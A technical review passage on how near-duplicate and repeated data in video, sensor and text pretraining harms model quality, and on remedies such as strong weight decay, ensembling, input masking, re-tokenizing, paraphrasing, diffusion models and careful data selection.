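Martinović and colleagues tested whether taking more near-duplicate frames from the same footage helps StreamMAE, their improved version of the method. They trained the larger model on the same 12 hours of London video at 3.75, 7.5 or 15 frames per second. The highest rate gave four times as many frames and updates as the lowest, but the Cityscapes score fell from 69.0 to 65.2 and the ADE20K score from 32.7 to 30.1. At 15 frames per second, the window of 2,048 frames covers only about two minutes, so each batch is less varied.

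Shorter windows also hurt performance when the frame rate stayed the same. With 50 hours of video and no random frame dropping, cutting the batch from 512 frames (136 seconds) to 128 frames (34 seconds) lowered the Cityscapes score from 73.6 to 72.2 and the ADE20K score from 36.4 to 34.2. These drops are mild for a window a quarter as long, although smaller batches may affect training in other ways too.

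Using every frame in a large window did not help either. The small model with an ordinary MAE scored 57.9 on Cityscapes when each update used all 2,048 frames, and 61.3 when each update used a random quarter of them. The learning rate may explain part of this gap, because the researchers raised it in proportion to the number of frames per update. That rule is common for varied samples, but it may make the steps too large when the extra frames add little information.

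Repeated passes over the footage helped, but new footage helped more. The table gives results for the larger StreamMAE model.

| Training video | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, one pass | 81.1 | 69.0 | 32.7 |
| 12 hours, two passes | 81.3 | 70.3 | 33.3 |
| 25 hours, one pass | 81.6 | 72.5 | 35.0 |
| 12 hours, four passes | 81.5 | 71.7 | 33.9 |
| 50 hours, one pass | 81.9 | 73.8 | 35.6 |

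The second pass over the video added 1.3 points on Cityscapes, about 37% of the 3.5 points gained from a similar amount of new video. On ADE20K, it gave about 26% of the benefit. In text, a second epoch is worth almost as much as fresh data, but the two cases aren't equivalent because the video model had already used each frame about 512 times during the first pass. The new video also came from nine other cities, so it added variety that a longer walk through London might not have.

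### Reducing the drop

StreamMAE keeps the MAE's reconstruction task and changes how it prepares each batch. The next table shows the effect of adding the changes one at a time to the small model.

| Training on the London video in order | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAE, 512 consecutive frames per update | 60.8 | 23.2 |
| + a random quarter of 2,048 frames | 61.3 | 23.9 |
| + random colour changes and skipping of network layers | 62.6 | 25.1 |
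| + a random region of each frame, then the usual crop | 62.8 | 26.1 |
| + a preference for regions that move | 63.8 | 26.1 |

The method finds moving regions by comparing each frame with the previous one. Half the time, it picks whichever of four candidate regions has the largest average pixel change. Otherwise, it uses the usual random crop.

With all the changes, the small model scored slightly above the model trained on random batches (63.8 against 63.5 on Cityscapes, and 26.1 against 25.9 on ADE20K). The larger model nearly matched or beat its random-batch equivalent on all five downstream tasks. But the random-batch models used an MAE without these changes, some of which might have improved those models too. The results show that a model can learn well from video in order, but not how much of the gain comes from offsetting the near-duplicates.

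Earlier work on continuous video mostly used a replay buffer, a store of past frames that gives each batch more variety. Martinović and colleagues tried one such method, MemoryStoryboard, which drew 448 of the 512 samples in each batch from its buffer. It scored 49.2 on Cityscapes, compared with 61.3 for the ordinary MAE. This isn't a fair test of replay buffers in general, because MemoryStoryboard uses a contrastive training task and its developers designed it for another type of network.

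### Are similar gradients to blame?

A rival explanation is that consecutive updates are too similar. Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* that video changes so slowly that each batch pushes the parameters in almost the same direction as the one before. The model then moves too far in that direction on very little new information.

Their remedy removes the part of each gradient that repeats recent ones. If *g* is the current gradient and *c* is a running average of past gradients, the update uses

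*u* = *g* − ((*g* · *c*)/(*c* · *c*)) × *c*.

The second term is the part of *g* that points along *c*, so subtracting it leaves *u* at right angles to *c*. If *g* and *c* have a cosine similarity of 0.9, *u* is about 44% as long as *g* (√(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44). If they are unrelated, *u* is almost the same as *g*. An optimizer such as AdamW then uses *u* in place of the gradient.

Han and colleagues took a trained image model and continued to train it on a single video of Venice, in order. They used DoRA, a method that teaches one copy of a network to match the features of another. Before this training, the model got 74.4% on ImageNet in a test that labels each image by its nearest neighbours. Afterwards it got 1.8% with the ordinary optimizer and 51.8% with a modified one. But each batch held 32 clips that started only a sixtieth of a second apart, so the clips within a batch were near-duplicates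 too, and the experiment can't show whether the drop came from similarity within batches or between successive ones.

A second experiment separated them better. Han and colleagues trained VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video clips, on Something-Something V2, a dataset of short videos of people handling objects. They took four clips from each video and arranged them in two ways. In the first, a batch held all four clips of 128 videos, and the next batch held clips from other videos. In the second, a batch held one clip from each of 512 videos, and the next batch held the next clip from the same videos. The second arrangement therefore made each batch more varied but consecutive batches more alike.

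They froze the trained model and added a small classifier to recognize the actions. It scored 54.9% with shuffled clips, 46.1% with batches that had several clips per video, and 30.3% with batches that returned to the same videos. On another dataset, Kinetics-400, the scores were in the same order but much closer together, at 46.3%, 44.7% and 43.5%.

This appears to contradict the London experiment, where overlap between batches was harmless. The difference may come from how the batches change. The London window replaces its frames gradually, while Han and colleagues' second arrangement replaces all 512 videos at once after four batches, which may pull the model first one way and then another. The blocks of text that did so much harm in Chai and Xiong's experiment also changed abruptly. The methods differ too, since MAE trains on single images and VideoMAE on clips. Neither group tested the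 other's arrangement, so the cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

Han and colleagues' remedy recovered only part of the lost performance. On Something-Something V2, it raised scores from 46.1% to 48.0% and from 30.3% to 32.6%, closing about a fifth and a tenth of the gap to shuffled clips, respectively. On the London video, it lowered the small MAE's Cityscapes score from 61.3 to 58.3 and raised the larger one's from 58.2 to 60.6. The MAE's gradients weren't positively correlated to begin with, so the remedy had little to correct there.

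These experiments suggest that most of the harm from consecutive near-duplicate frames comes from their order. Shuffling the London frames removed it, even though the model used each frame just as often. This effect differs from the one in experiments with repeated documents, where the researchers had already mixed the copies through the data.

Some ordinary redundancy probably remains after shuffling, because the dataset has only 162,000 frames from one city. The larger model scored 67.8 on Cityscapes after training on random London batches and 72.3 after the same number of steps on ImageNet, but the type of image could also explain that difference. Martinović and colleagues don't report pre-training loss, so we can't tell whether it improved while the downstream scores fell.

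### When one part of an input gives away another

Redundancy inside a single input can cause problems even if the dataset has no repeated examples. Masked training is useful only if the model has to infer the hidden part from its surroundings. In a video clip, if part of the scene doesn't move, a patch hidden in one frame may still be visible in the next, and the model can copy it.

An MAE trained on single frames can't copy between frames, so copying doesn't explain the drop on the London video. It matters for models that see several frames at once. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that Han and colleagues later used, and it dealt with the problem by changing which patches are hidden.

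VideoMAE takes 16 frames and divides them into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long. A clip therefore has eight time steps. Suppose a patch belongs to a part of the scene that doesn't move, and the method hides each block independently with probability *m*. If the patch is hidden at one time step, the chance that it is visible in at least one of the other seven is

1 − *m*⁷.

When a video is divided into eight time steps and 75% of its blocks are hidden at random, a ratio that works well for single images, a hidden patch that doesn't move has an 87% chance of being visible at another time step. With 90% hidden, the chance is still 52%. Tong and colleagues therefore hid the same positions at every time step, which they call tube masking, so that a hidden patch that doesn't move is never visible at another step, whatever the ratio.

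They compared the masks by fine-tuning a ViT-B model to recognize actions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the mask hides | Something-Something V2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 16 frames, completely | 61.5 | 76.5 |
| 90% of blocks, chosen at random | 68.3 | 79.5 |
| 75% of positions, at all time steps | 68.0 | 79.8 |
| 90% of positions, at all time steps | 69.6 | 80.0 |

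Hiding whole frames gave the worst results, and it leaves every unmoving patch visible in the two remaining frames. With 90% of patches hidden, tube masking beat random masking on both datasets. But on Something-Something V2, tube masking at 75% did slightly worse than random masking at 90%, so copying from other frames isn't the only problem. With more patches visible, the model can also fill in a hidden patch from its neighbours in the same frame.

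The differences are larger on Something-Something V2 because its actions depend on movement. Tong and colleagues suggest that many Kinetics videos can be recognized from the scene alone, so a model that learned little about movement would lose less there.

The best masking ratio seems to depend on how redundant the input is. BERT hides 15% of the words in a text, and image models often hide 75% of the patches, but the video model VideoMAE works best with 90% to 95% hidden. Tong and colleagues also found that halving the gap between frames lowered VideoMAE's accuracy on Something-Something V2 from 69.6% to 68.9%.

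### Why a lower loss can mean an easier task

The lowest loss any model can reach depends on how much the visible part reveals about the hidden part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden patch contains 100 bits of detail, and a visible copy in the next frame supplies all but 5 of them. A model that has learned only to copy can reach a loss of 5 bits. If the mask hides the copy too, even the best possible model might have a loss of 60 bits, and it would need to know a lot about objects and movement to reach that. The copying model has a much lower loss but may have learned far less.

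Losses from different masks or training tasks therefore can't be compared. Tong and colleagues compared masks by accuracy, not reconstruction loss, so their results show that easier masks go with worse downstream performance, but not how far the loss fell.

Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, measured how little can be learned from the loss across different settings. They trained 30 speech models on 960 hours of recordings, hiding 40% to 80% of the audio and using batches of 15 to 120 minutes. The training method, BEST-RQ, assigns each piece of sound a code using a fixed random rule, and the model predicts the codes of the hidden pieces.

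If almost none of the audio were hidden, the model could reach a very low loss just by imitating the fixed rule, and it would learn little about speech. Hiding more raises the loss because the model has to use the surrounding sound, but this teaches it which sounds tend to follow each other.

Whetten and colleagues tested the pre-trained models on speech transcription. The correlation between final pre-training loss and word error rate (the share of words transcribed wrongly) was −0.33 when the models were fine-tuned and −0.30 when they were frozen. Models with a higher loss tended to make slightly fewer errors, but the loss accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in error rate. On a test of whether two recordings come from the same speaker, the correlation was −0.60, although most models had nearly the same error rate. Batch size varied along with the masking, so the results can't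 be attributed to masking alone.

They also tested a measure that doesn't depend on the training task. It takes the features that a model produces for about an hour of audio and estimates how many independent directions they vary in. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the total in each direction (calculated from the singular values of the feature matrix), the effective rank is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

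The rank is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 100 if it is spread equally over 100 directions. The rank a quarter of the way through pre-training had a correlation of −0.91 with the final word error rate after fine-tuning, compared with −0.32 for the loss at the same point. It worked less well for recognizing speakers or transcribing Basque, where the models performed too similarly to tell apart.

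### Tasks that a model can solve with a shortcut

Similar problems arise when the training task is about time. In *No More Shortcuts*, Dave, Jenni and Shah (2023) trained a model to find frames that were out of order in a short sequence, and to judge how many frames had been skipped between neighbours. Both tasks should teach the model how people and objects move. But if the frames are cropped in the same way, the model may be able to solve both tasks from a small patch of background.

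To check this, Dave and colleagues trained models on only a 32-by-32-pixel patch, about 2% of the full frame. They then repeated the test with a separate random crop for every frame, so the background no longer lined up. The table gives scores on the training tasks, in percent.

| What the model sees | Finding misplaced frames | Judging skipped frames |
|---|---|---|
| Full frames, same crop for all | 87.6 | 57.9 |
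| Small patch, same crop for all | 78.2 | 52.3 |
| Full frames, separate crops | 84.1 | 56.8 |
| Small patch, separate crops | 26.1 | 33.1 |

With the same crop for all frames, the small patch was almost enough to solve the tasks. With separate crops, it was nearly useless, and its score on the second task was no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Separate crops made the tasks harder for a model that saw full frames, but they improved its features. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.9% on UCF101 and from 55.6% to 58.7% on HMDB51, two datasets of human actions.

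Making the training task harder improved probe accuracy only up to a point. Dave and colleagues varied how far away in the video the misplaced frames came from. When they came from at least eight frames away, the model scored 81.3% on the training task and its probe accuracy on HMDB51 was 56.5%. When they came from within 64 frames, the training task score fell to 74.4% and probe accuracy was the best, at 58.7%. When they came from within eight frames, the training task score fell to 61.2% and probe accuracy was 56.7%.

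These scores show that doing better on the training task can go with worse features. They aren't losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss fell as downstream performance got worse. The cause is also different from repetition. Fresh documents remove the harm of repeated ones, but more varied videos wouldn't remove the shortcut if the training procedure still cropped all the frames in the same way.

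### Recordings cut into overlapping windows

Medical signals and other sensor data can be redundant both across time and inside one input. Overlapping windows from one recording are near-duplicates, like neighbouring video frames. The experiments above did not include such data, but their results suggest which choices would matter.

A batch of windows from many patients would be varied even though the dataset as a whole is redundant, but a batch of consecutive windows from one patient would resemble the London video in its original order. Starting windows closer together to get more of them from each recording might add as little as raising the frame rate did.

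Overlap can also make held-out loss misleadingly low, as near-copies did in web text. If a researcher assigns windows to the training and held-out sets at random, most held-out windows will share several seconds with a window the model has trained on. Keeping each recording, or better still all of a patient's recordings, in a single set avoids this.

Leakage inside a window is a separate risk. Electrodes placed close together on the scalp pick up similar signals, so a model that fills in hidden pieces of an EEG may be able to copy from a neighbouring electrode. This could have contributed to the result in *LaBraM at Scale*, where training loss kept falling while some downstream scores declined. One way to test this would be to hide the same stretch of time on all electrodes, as tube masking hides the same position in all frames of a video, and compare the downstream scores.

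## Which changes to training reduce the harm?

Several changes to training let a model repeat the same data more times before it gets worse. Much stronger weight decay has the best support. Averaging several models, altering the text on each pass and repeating only the best data can also help. Held-out loss improved in most of these experiments, but downstream gains were less consistent, and some came from models so small that they barely beat guessing. These remedies are for already shuffled data, whereas the fixes for ordered video mostly made each batch more varied.

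### Stronger weight decay

An early remedy was dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Xue and colleagues identified it in 2023 as a reliable way to limit the damage from repeated text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* later tested dropout rates from 10% to 90% on a 1-billion-parameter next-token model trained for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. Dropout improved the model, but the gains levelled off before training ended.

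*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies how low held-out loss can go when text is limited but compute isn't. The researchers trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, loss rose after too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epoch count together for each model size.

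| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best epoch count | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With the AdamW optimizer, each step shrinks every parameter by the learning rate times the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% per step, so a parameter that gets no other updates halves in about 6,900 steps. A weight decay of 3.2 removes 0.32% per step and halves it in about 220. What the parameters store therefore fades unless training keeps renewing it. Patterns shared by many documents come up in almost every batch, but the exact wording of one document comes up only once per epoch, which probably explains why strong weight decay discourages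 memorization.

With these settings, held-out loss fell at every increase in model size and followed

*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02,

with *N* in billions of parameters. The best model with ordinary weight decay had a loss of 3.75. The tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters matched what the ordinary recipe would achieve with 2.09 times as much text. The rise in loss that other groups saw in large models on small datasets is therefore partly a result of weak regularization.

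A larger experiment by Fang and colleagues shows the effect on downstream tasks most clearly. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, starting from a weight decay of 0.0316. The table gives a normalized average score over 22 tasks.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
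| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Training for ten epochs with the usual weight decay lowered the score by 0.061, and doubling weight decay recovered a little over half of that loss. On fresh text, raising weight decay made the score slightly worse. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs. At ten epochs, that would multiply it by 3.2, but doubling it worked better than tripling it.

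Fang and colleagues' best weight decay at ten epochs, about 0.06, is below the 0.1 that Kim and colleagues started from. The amount of text per parameter may explain much of the difference. Fang and colleagues' models had two unique tokens per parameter at ten epochs, while Kim and colleagues' largest model had 0.14. In Kim and colleagues' results, the best weight decay rose as text per parameter fell. Using a weight decay of 3.2 in a run with plenty of text per parameter would probably make the model worse.

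### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, with different starting parameters and data orders, and averaged their outputs. Each model overfits in its own way, so some of the errors cancel. Averaging eight models of 300 million parameters each gave a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for one of them. Averaging three was enough to get below 3.43, the lowest loss their formula predicts for a single model of any size.

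As Kim and colleagues added models to the ensemble, the best setting moved towards more epochs and less weight decay, so each member overfitted more. They eventually used twice the epochs and half the weight decay of the best single model. Their best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched an ordinary recipe with 3.75 times as much text. Their headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

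An ensemble of eight models needs eight times as much compute per prediction as a single model. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used the ensemble to generate new text, then trained one model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original data. That model reached a loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

Downstream results improved too. The researchers chose their recipes by held-out loss and ran three question-answering tests only at the end, so they could not have tuned the recipes to those tests. The best ensemble beat the best model without the stronger regularization by about 9% on average, and the best distilled model beat the unregularized 300-million-parameter model by about 7%.

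A second test shows how much of such a gain comes from other changes. Kim and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 3.2 3B, an open model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

| Model | Average accuracy on three mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 24.3 |
| One epoch with the original settings | 30.6 |
| One epoch with smaller batches | 34.5 |
| Several epochs with smaller batches | 35.8 |
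| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6 |
| One epoch on all 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble beat the model trained on all 73 billion tokens, about eighteen times as much text, but the single model trained for several epochs did not. Most of the single model's gain over the original settings came from smaller batches, which the 73-billion-token model didn't use. The extra epochs added only 1.3 points. Weight decay didn't help here, perhaps because the model had already learned from so much other text.

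### Hiding part of the input

A model can recognize a repeated document from its exact wording and then recite the next word. Covering some of the earlier words makes this harder. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, add a second prediction task to ordinary training. The model predicts the next token once from the normal passage and once from a copy in which a mask marker replaces a random share of the tokens. The training loss is

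loss on the normal passage + λ × loss on the masked passage,

where λ sets the weight of the second task. The finished model works like any other next-token model, but each training step needs about twice the compute.

The researchers compared this method with a baseline that already had strong weight decay, so the gains are in addition to those from weight decay. On 100 million tokens of web text, the masked task lowered held-out loss at all five model sizes and with all five random seeds. The gain was about 0.006 nats for a 72-million-parameter model and 0.03 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. With settings tuned only on web text, the method also lowered loss on code by 0.008 to 0.020. According to Xu and colleagues' fitted scaling law, the gain is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much unique text.

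Many of the largest model's biggest improvements were in predicting a common word or symbol, such as "and" or a closing bracket, after unusual text like rare names, mixed alphabets or badly formatted web pages. A model that depends less on the exact preceding words should do better there.

The downstream evidence is much weaker. The largest model trained with the masked task scored better than the baseline on six of eight measures. Its biggest gain was on the yes/no questions in BoolQ, where it scored 55.3% and the baseline scored 45.1%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on SciQ, a science quiz, rose from 57.8% to 60.0%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points on each score. The other changes in accuracy were under one point. Models trained on so little text have learned too little for these tests to distinguish them reliably.

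### Changing the tokens on each pass

Another way to vary repeated text is to split it into different tokens. Many models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together. BPE-dropout skips some of these merges at random, so a word can be one token on one pass and two shorter tokens on the next. Chai and Xiong tested it on models with 45 million parameters, skipping 5% of merges.

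| Epochs | Change in held-out loss from re-tokenizing (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Re-tokenizing raised held-out loss when there was little repetition and lowered it when there was a lot. Between four and sixteen epochs, loss rose by 0.218 without re-tokenizing and by 0.054 with it. Even with re-tokenizing, the sixteen-epoch run ended 0.064 above the four-epoch run that used ordinary tokens, so a developer who is free to choose the number of epochs would do better to stop at four. Switching re-tokenizing off for the last fifth of training helped short runs but hurt the sixteen-epoch run. The method also produces more tokens from the same text, which takes extra compute, and Chai and Xiong measured only held-out loss.

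*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tests a wider set of changes, all on a model with 150 million parameters and only 75 million tokens of training data. The table gives the lowest loss for each change.

| Change to the training text | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a mask marker | 3.910 | 28 |
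| Replace 15% of input tokens with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half of the passages backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half of the passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, mostly the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, all distances equally often | 4.016 | 32 |

Random tokens probably work better than mask markers because the model has to identify which tokens are wrong, while a marker shows where a token is missing. Changes helped least when they altered the training task most. For example, a model that predicts tokens at all five distances equally often trains on next-token prediction only a fifth of the time.

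Combining changes could nearly cancel the benefit. Random replacement at 15% together with predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, barely better than no change, because the replaced words removed context that the longer predictions need. With only 5% replacement, the same pair plus backwards reading gave the best result, 3.805. These experiments used a weight decay of only 0.033, so part of the gain might disappear against a strongly regularized baseline. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on a similar amount of text, weight decay lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42.

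All the augmented models beat the baseline's average score of 41.0% on five downstream tests. The model with the lowest loss scored 42.9%, but four-fifths of its gain comes from one test, COPA, where its score rose from 50% to 58%. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects, so guessing would score 50%. Averaged over the other four tests, the gain is under half a point, and on one of them, PIQA, the score fell by 2.8 points. The drop in held-out loss is clear, but the downstream scores are too noisy to show whether the model became more useful.

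### Paraphrases and explanations

Developers can also rewrite the text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared plain repeats with two kinds of rewriting. They further trained several sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 36 recent documents the models hadn't seen before: computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports. Each of the 100 training steps included the documents or rewritten versions of them, and ordinary web text filled the rest of the batch.

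The researchers trained some models on only the originals, and others on the originals and nine paraphrases in turn. A third group also got each document rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers, and a fourth got only those rewritten versions. Every group had the same number of tokens about the documents. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents and about conclusions that follow from them. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, in a set-up that resumed its original pre-training as closely as possible.

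| What the model saw | Stated facts (%) | Conclusions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and recast versions | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Recast versions only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Paraphrases were no better than exact repeats here. On the 322 questions about conclusions, the two groups differed by about one question. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases beat exact repeats only when batches were small, and suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. The recast versions helped much more, especially in larger models. A model with 1 billion parameters gained little from them.

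Because a language model wrote the recast versions and a related model wrote the questions, Lee and colleagues checked whether the recasting gave away the answers. The recast versions contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals did. But the rewriting model could still have added explanations and background that the originals lacked, in which case the gain would come from new information as well as variety.

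These tests measure what a model learns from repeated documents, but not whether paraphrases reduce the harm that repetition does to the rest of the model's knowledge. Rewriting also takes compute, which comparisons may leave out. For example, Qin and colleagues trained models on up to 16 paraphrases of each document and did not count the compute used to write them, because developers can write them separately from training.

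### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models replace next-token prediction altogether. For each passage, the training procedure hides a share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write text, the model starts from a fully hidden passage and fills it in over several steps.

Repetition does less harm to diffusion models because they rarely train on the same problem twice. A ten-token passage gives a next-token model the same ten prediction problems on every pass, but a diffusion model can train on it with any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of hidden tokens. T5 may have tolerated 256 epochs for the same reason.

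*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* compares diffusion and next-token models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 96 billion tokens in total, and varies how many of those tokens were unique. The next-token model was better when there was plenty of unique text, but the diffusion model overtook it during training when there was little. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well on downstream tests as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion.

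A diffusion model trained for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description, and 33% on MMLU. The next-token models scored 41% and 29%. Guessing would score 25% on both tests. In a larger experiment, a diffusion model and a next-token model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code. The diffusion model overtook the next-token model early in training on one pair of coding tests, but only near the end on another pair.

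The strongest objection is that the next-token models had too little regularization. The researchers tested whether noise explained the gap. Hiding 10% of the input tokens improved the next-token model, as did dropout, but neither closed the gap. However, Xu and colleagues report that both kinds of model in that work had the usual weight decay of 0.1, and they raised it for both. The table gives held-out loss for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens.

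| Model | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's advantage disappeared. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the 0.06 gap in the last column doesn't show that diffusion was worse. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also supports the same objection. It attributes the benefit mainly to randomly hiding input tokens, and reports that next-token models with dropout and weight decay could match and sometimes beat diffusion models.

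Neither objection fully rebuts the downstream results, because Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model only on held-out loss. Comparing the downstream scores of a diffusion model and a strongly regularized next-token model, both trained on at least 1 billion unique tokens, would be more conclusive.

Compute is the other drawback. A diffusion model needs more than 100 times as much training compute as a next-token model to perform its best, according to an estimate from the group that made the original claim. Generating text takes 16 to 4,700 times as many operations, depending on its length, if the diffusion model uses one step per token, though much of this work can run in parallel. Diffusion models also overfit eventually, and larger ones do so sooner.

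### Repeating better data

Developers who have to repeat data can choose which data to repeat. Fang and colleagues compared one epoch of RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset, with ten epochs of DCLM-baseline, the top tenth of RefinedWeb by quality score, using the same token budget for both. With weight decay adjusted for the repeats, ten epochs of the smaller dataset gave better average scores over 22 downstream tasks at every compute budget they tested.

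The result depends on the recipe and the amount of text. When too few unique tokens remained for the model's size, repeating the better data many times did worse than one pass over the larger set. Models with more training tokens per parameter could repeat the better data more often before the advantage disappeared. Fang and colleagues point out that two or three epochs of RefinedWeb might beat ten of DCLM-baseline when text is very scarce.

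They also tested which documents to keep when cutting DCLM-baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion, enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters. DCLM-baseline still contains many copies, so the choice of documents determines how many copies remain.

| Method | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all copies, then pick at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
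| Pick at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document with seven or more copies | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of the documents ranked best by quality and number of copies | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The first method keeps whole groups together, which leaves many copies in the smaller dataset, and the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. Picking at random leaves few copies. The 10-point gap in the average score is direct evidence that uneven repetition can hurt downstream tasks, which the controlled experiments on small repeated subsets didn't test. Some of the gap arises because keeping whole groups together leaves fewer different documents.

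The best method used no repeats, but it had trillions of tokens to choose from. When Fang and colleagues started from only 280 billion tokens, the best strategy repeated better documents more often.

Mixing fresh text with a scarce source can also help. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, studied models trained first on general web text and then on only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Continuing to mix in web text during the second stage lowered loss on the scarce source, even though the web text was largely unrelated to it. The improvement was equivalent to having up to 1.87 times as much of the scarce text. Mixing no longer helped with code when the model had already seen most of the scarce text during the first stage.

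Mixing in other data also improved downstream results for models with 8 billion parameters. Adding general instruction data raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and mixing general text with Basque raised accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. These experiments cover later training stages, so the benefit could be smaller when a scarce source is in the mixture from the start.

### Why small test runs mislead

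Developers usually choose a data mixture with short test runs. *Repetition Mismatch* explains how this can go wrong when one source is small. In an invented example, the full run has 1.6 billion tokens and 30% of them come from a source of 100 million, so the model sees that source 4.8 times. A test with one-sixteenth of the budget needs only 30 million tokens from the source, so it repeats nothing. Developers can't detect the harm from repeats with such a test, and relying on it will lead them to give the source too large a share.

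The remedy is to shrink the source along with the budget. If the test run uses only 6.25 million tokens of the source, the model again sees them 4.8 times. One experiment mixed 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia text with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the short test with the full source missed the best share by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the short test with the smaller source missed it by 0.10. With medical abstracts in place of Wikipedia text, the errors were 0.70 and 0.15.

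The correction isn't always needed or sufficient. Extrapolating with a straight line from two ordinary tests of different lengths came within 0.09 for the Wikipedia mixture, but used about three times as much compute as one corrected test. For a model with 30 million parameters, the corrected test had a larger error than the ordinary one (0.55 against 0.25). The correction keeps the number of repeats the same but gives the model one-sixteenth as much unique text per parameter, which also affects how much repetition the model tolerates. The researchers chose the best mixture by held-out loss on the high-quality source alone, so that mixture may not be best for downstream tasks.

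The best repeat count can change with model size, so tests on smaller models can mislead. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* therefore recommends using small models only to shortlist repeat counts, then testing those counts at the intended size. In its experiments, the shortlists included counts that gave low loss in models with 200 million and 520 million parameters.

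### One recipe for molecules, DNA and crystals

Most of these remedies come from work on text. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues at Q Labs tested a combination of them on scientific data, where new samples are expensive. They used the same design for DNA sequences, crystal structure files and molecules written as strings of characters.

The recipe gets an ensemble from a single training run. It divides part or all of the run into 64 cycles. In each cycle, the learning rate starts high and falls to 8% of its peak, while weight decay rises. It then saves a copy of the model. The jump back to a high learning rate pushes the next copy towards a different solution, so the copies make partly different errors. The final prediction is the average of the 64 copies' predictions.

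The model also reuses its layers. The molecule model has 12 different blocks of layers but runs ten of them three times, for 32 steps in all. This adds compute without adding parameters that could memorize the data, and fits Xue and colleagues' finding that repetition did less harm to models that used each layer twice. Two smaller changes are training the model in each cycle to also match the previous copy's predictions, and adding random noise to the parameters between cycles.

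In a run on 20 million tokens of molecules, held-out loss was 0.6095 for a tuned baseline, about 0.600 for individual copies and 0.5935 for the average of all 64 copies. Removing one part of the recipe at a time showed that averaging and layer reuse accounted for most of the gain.

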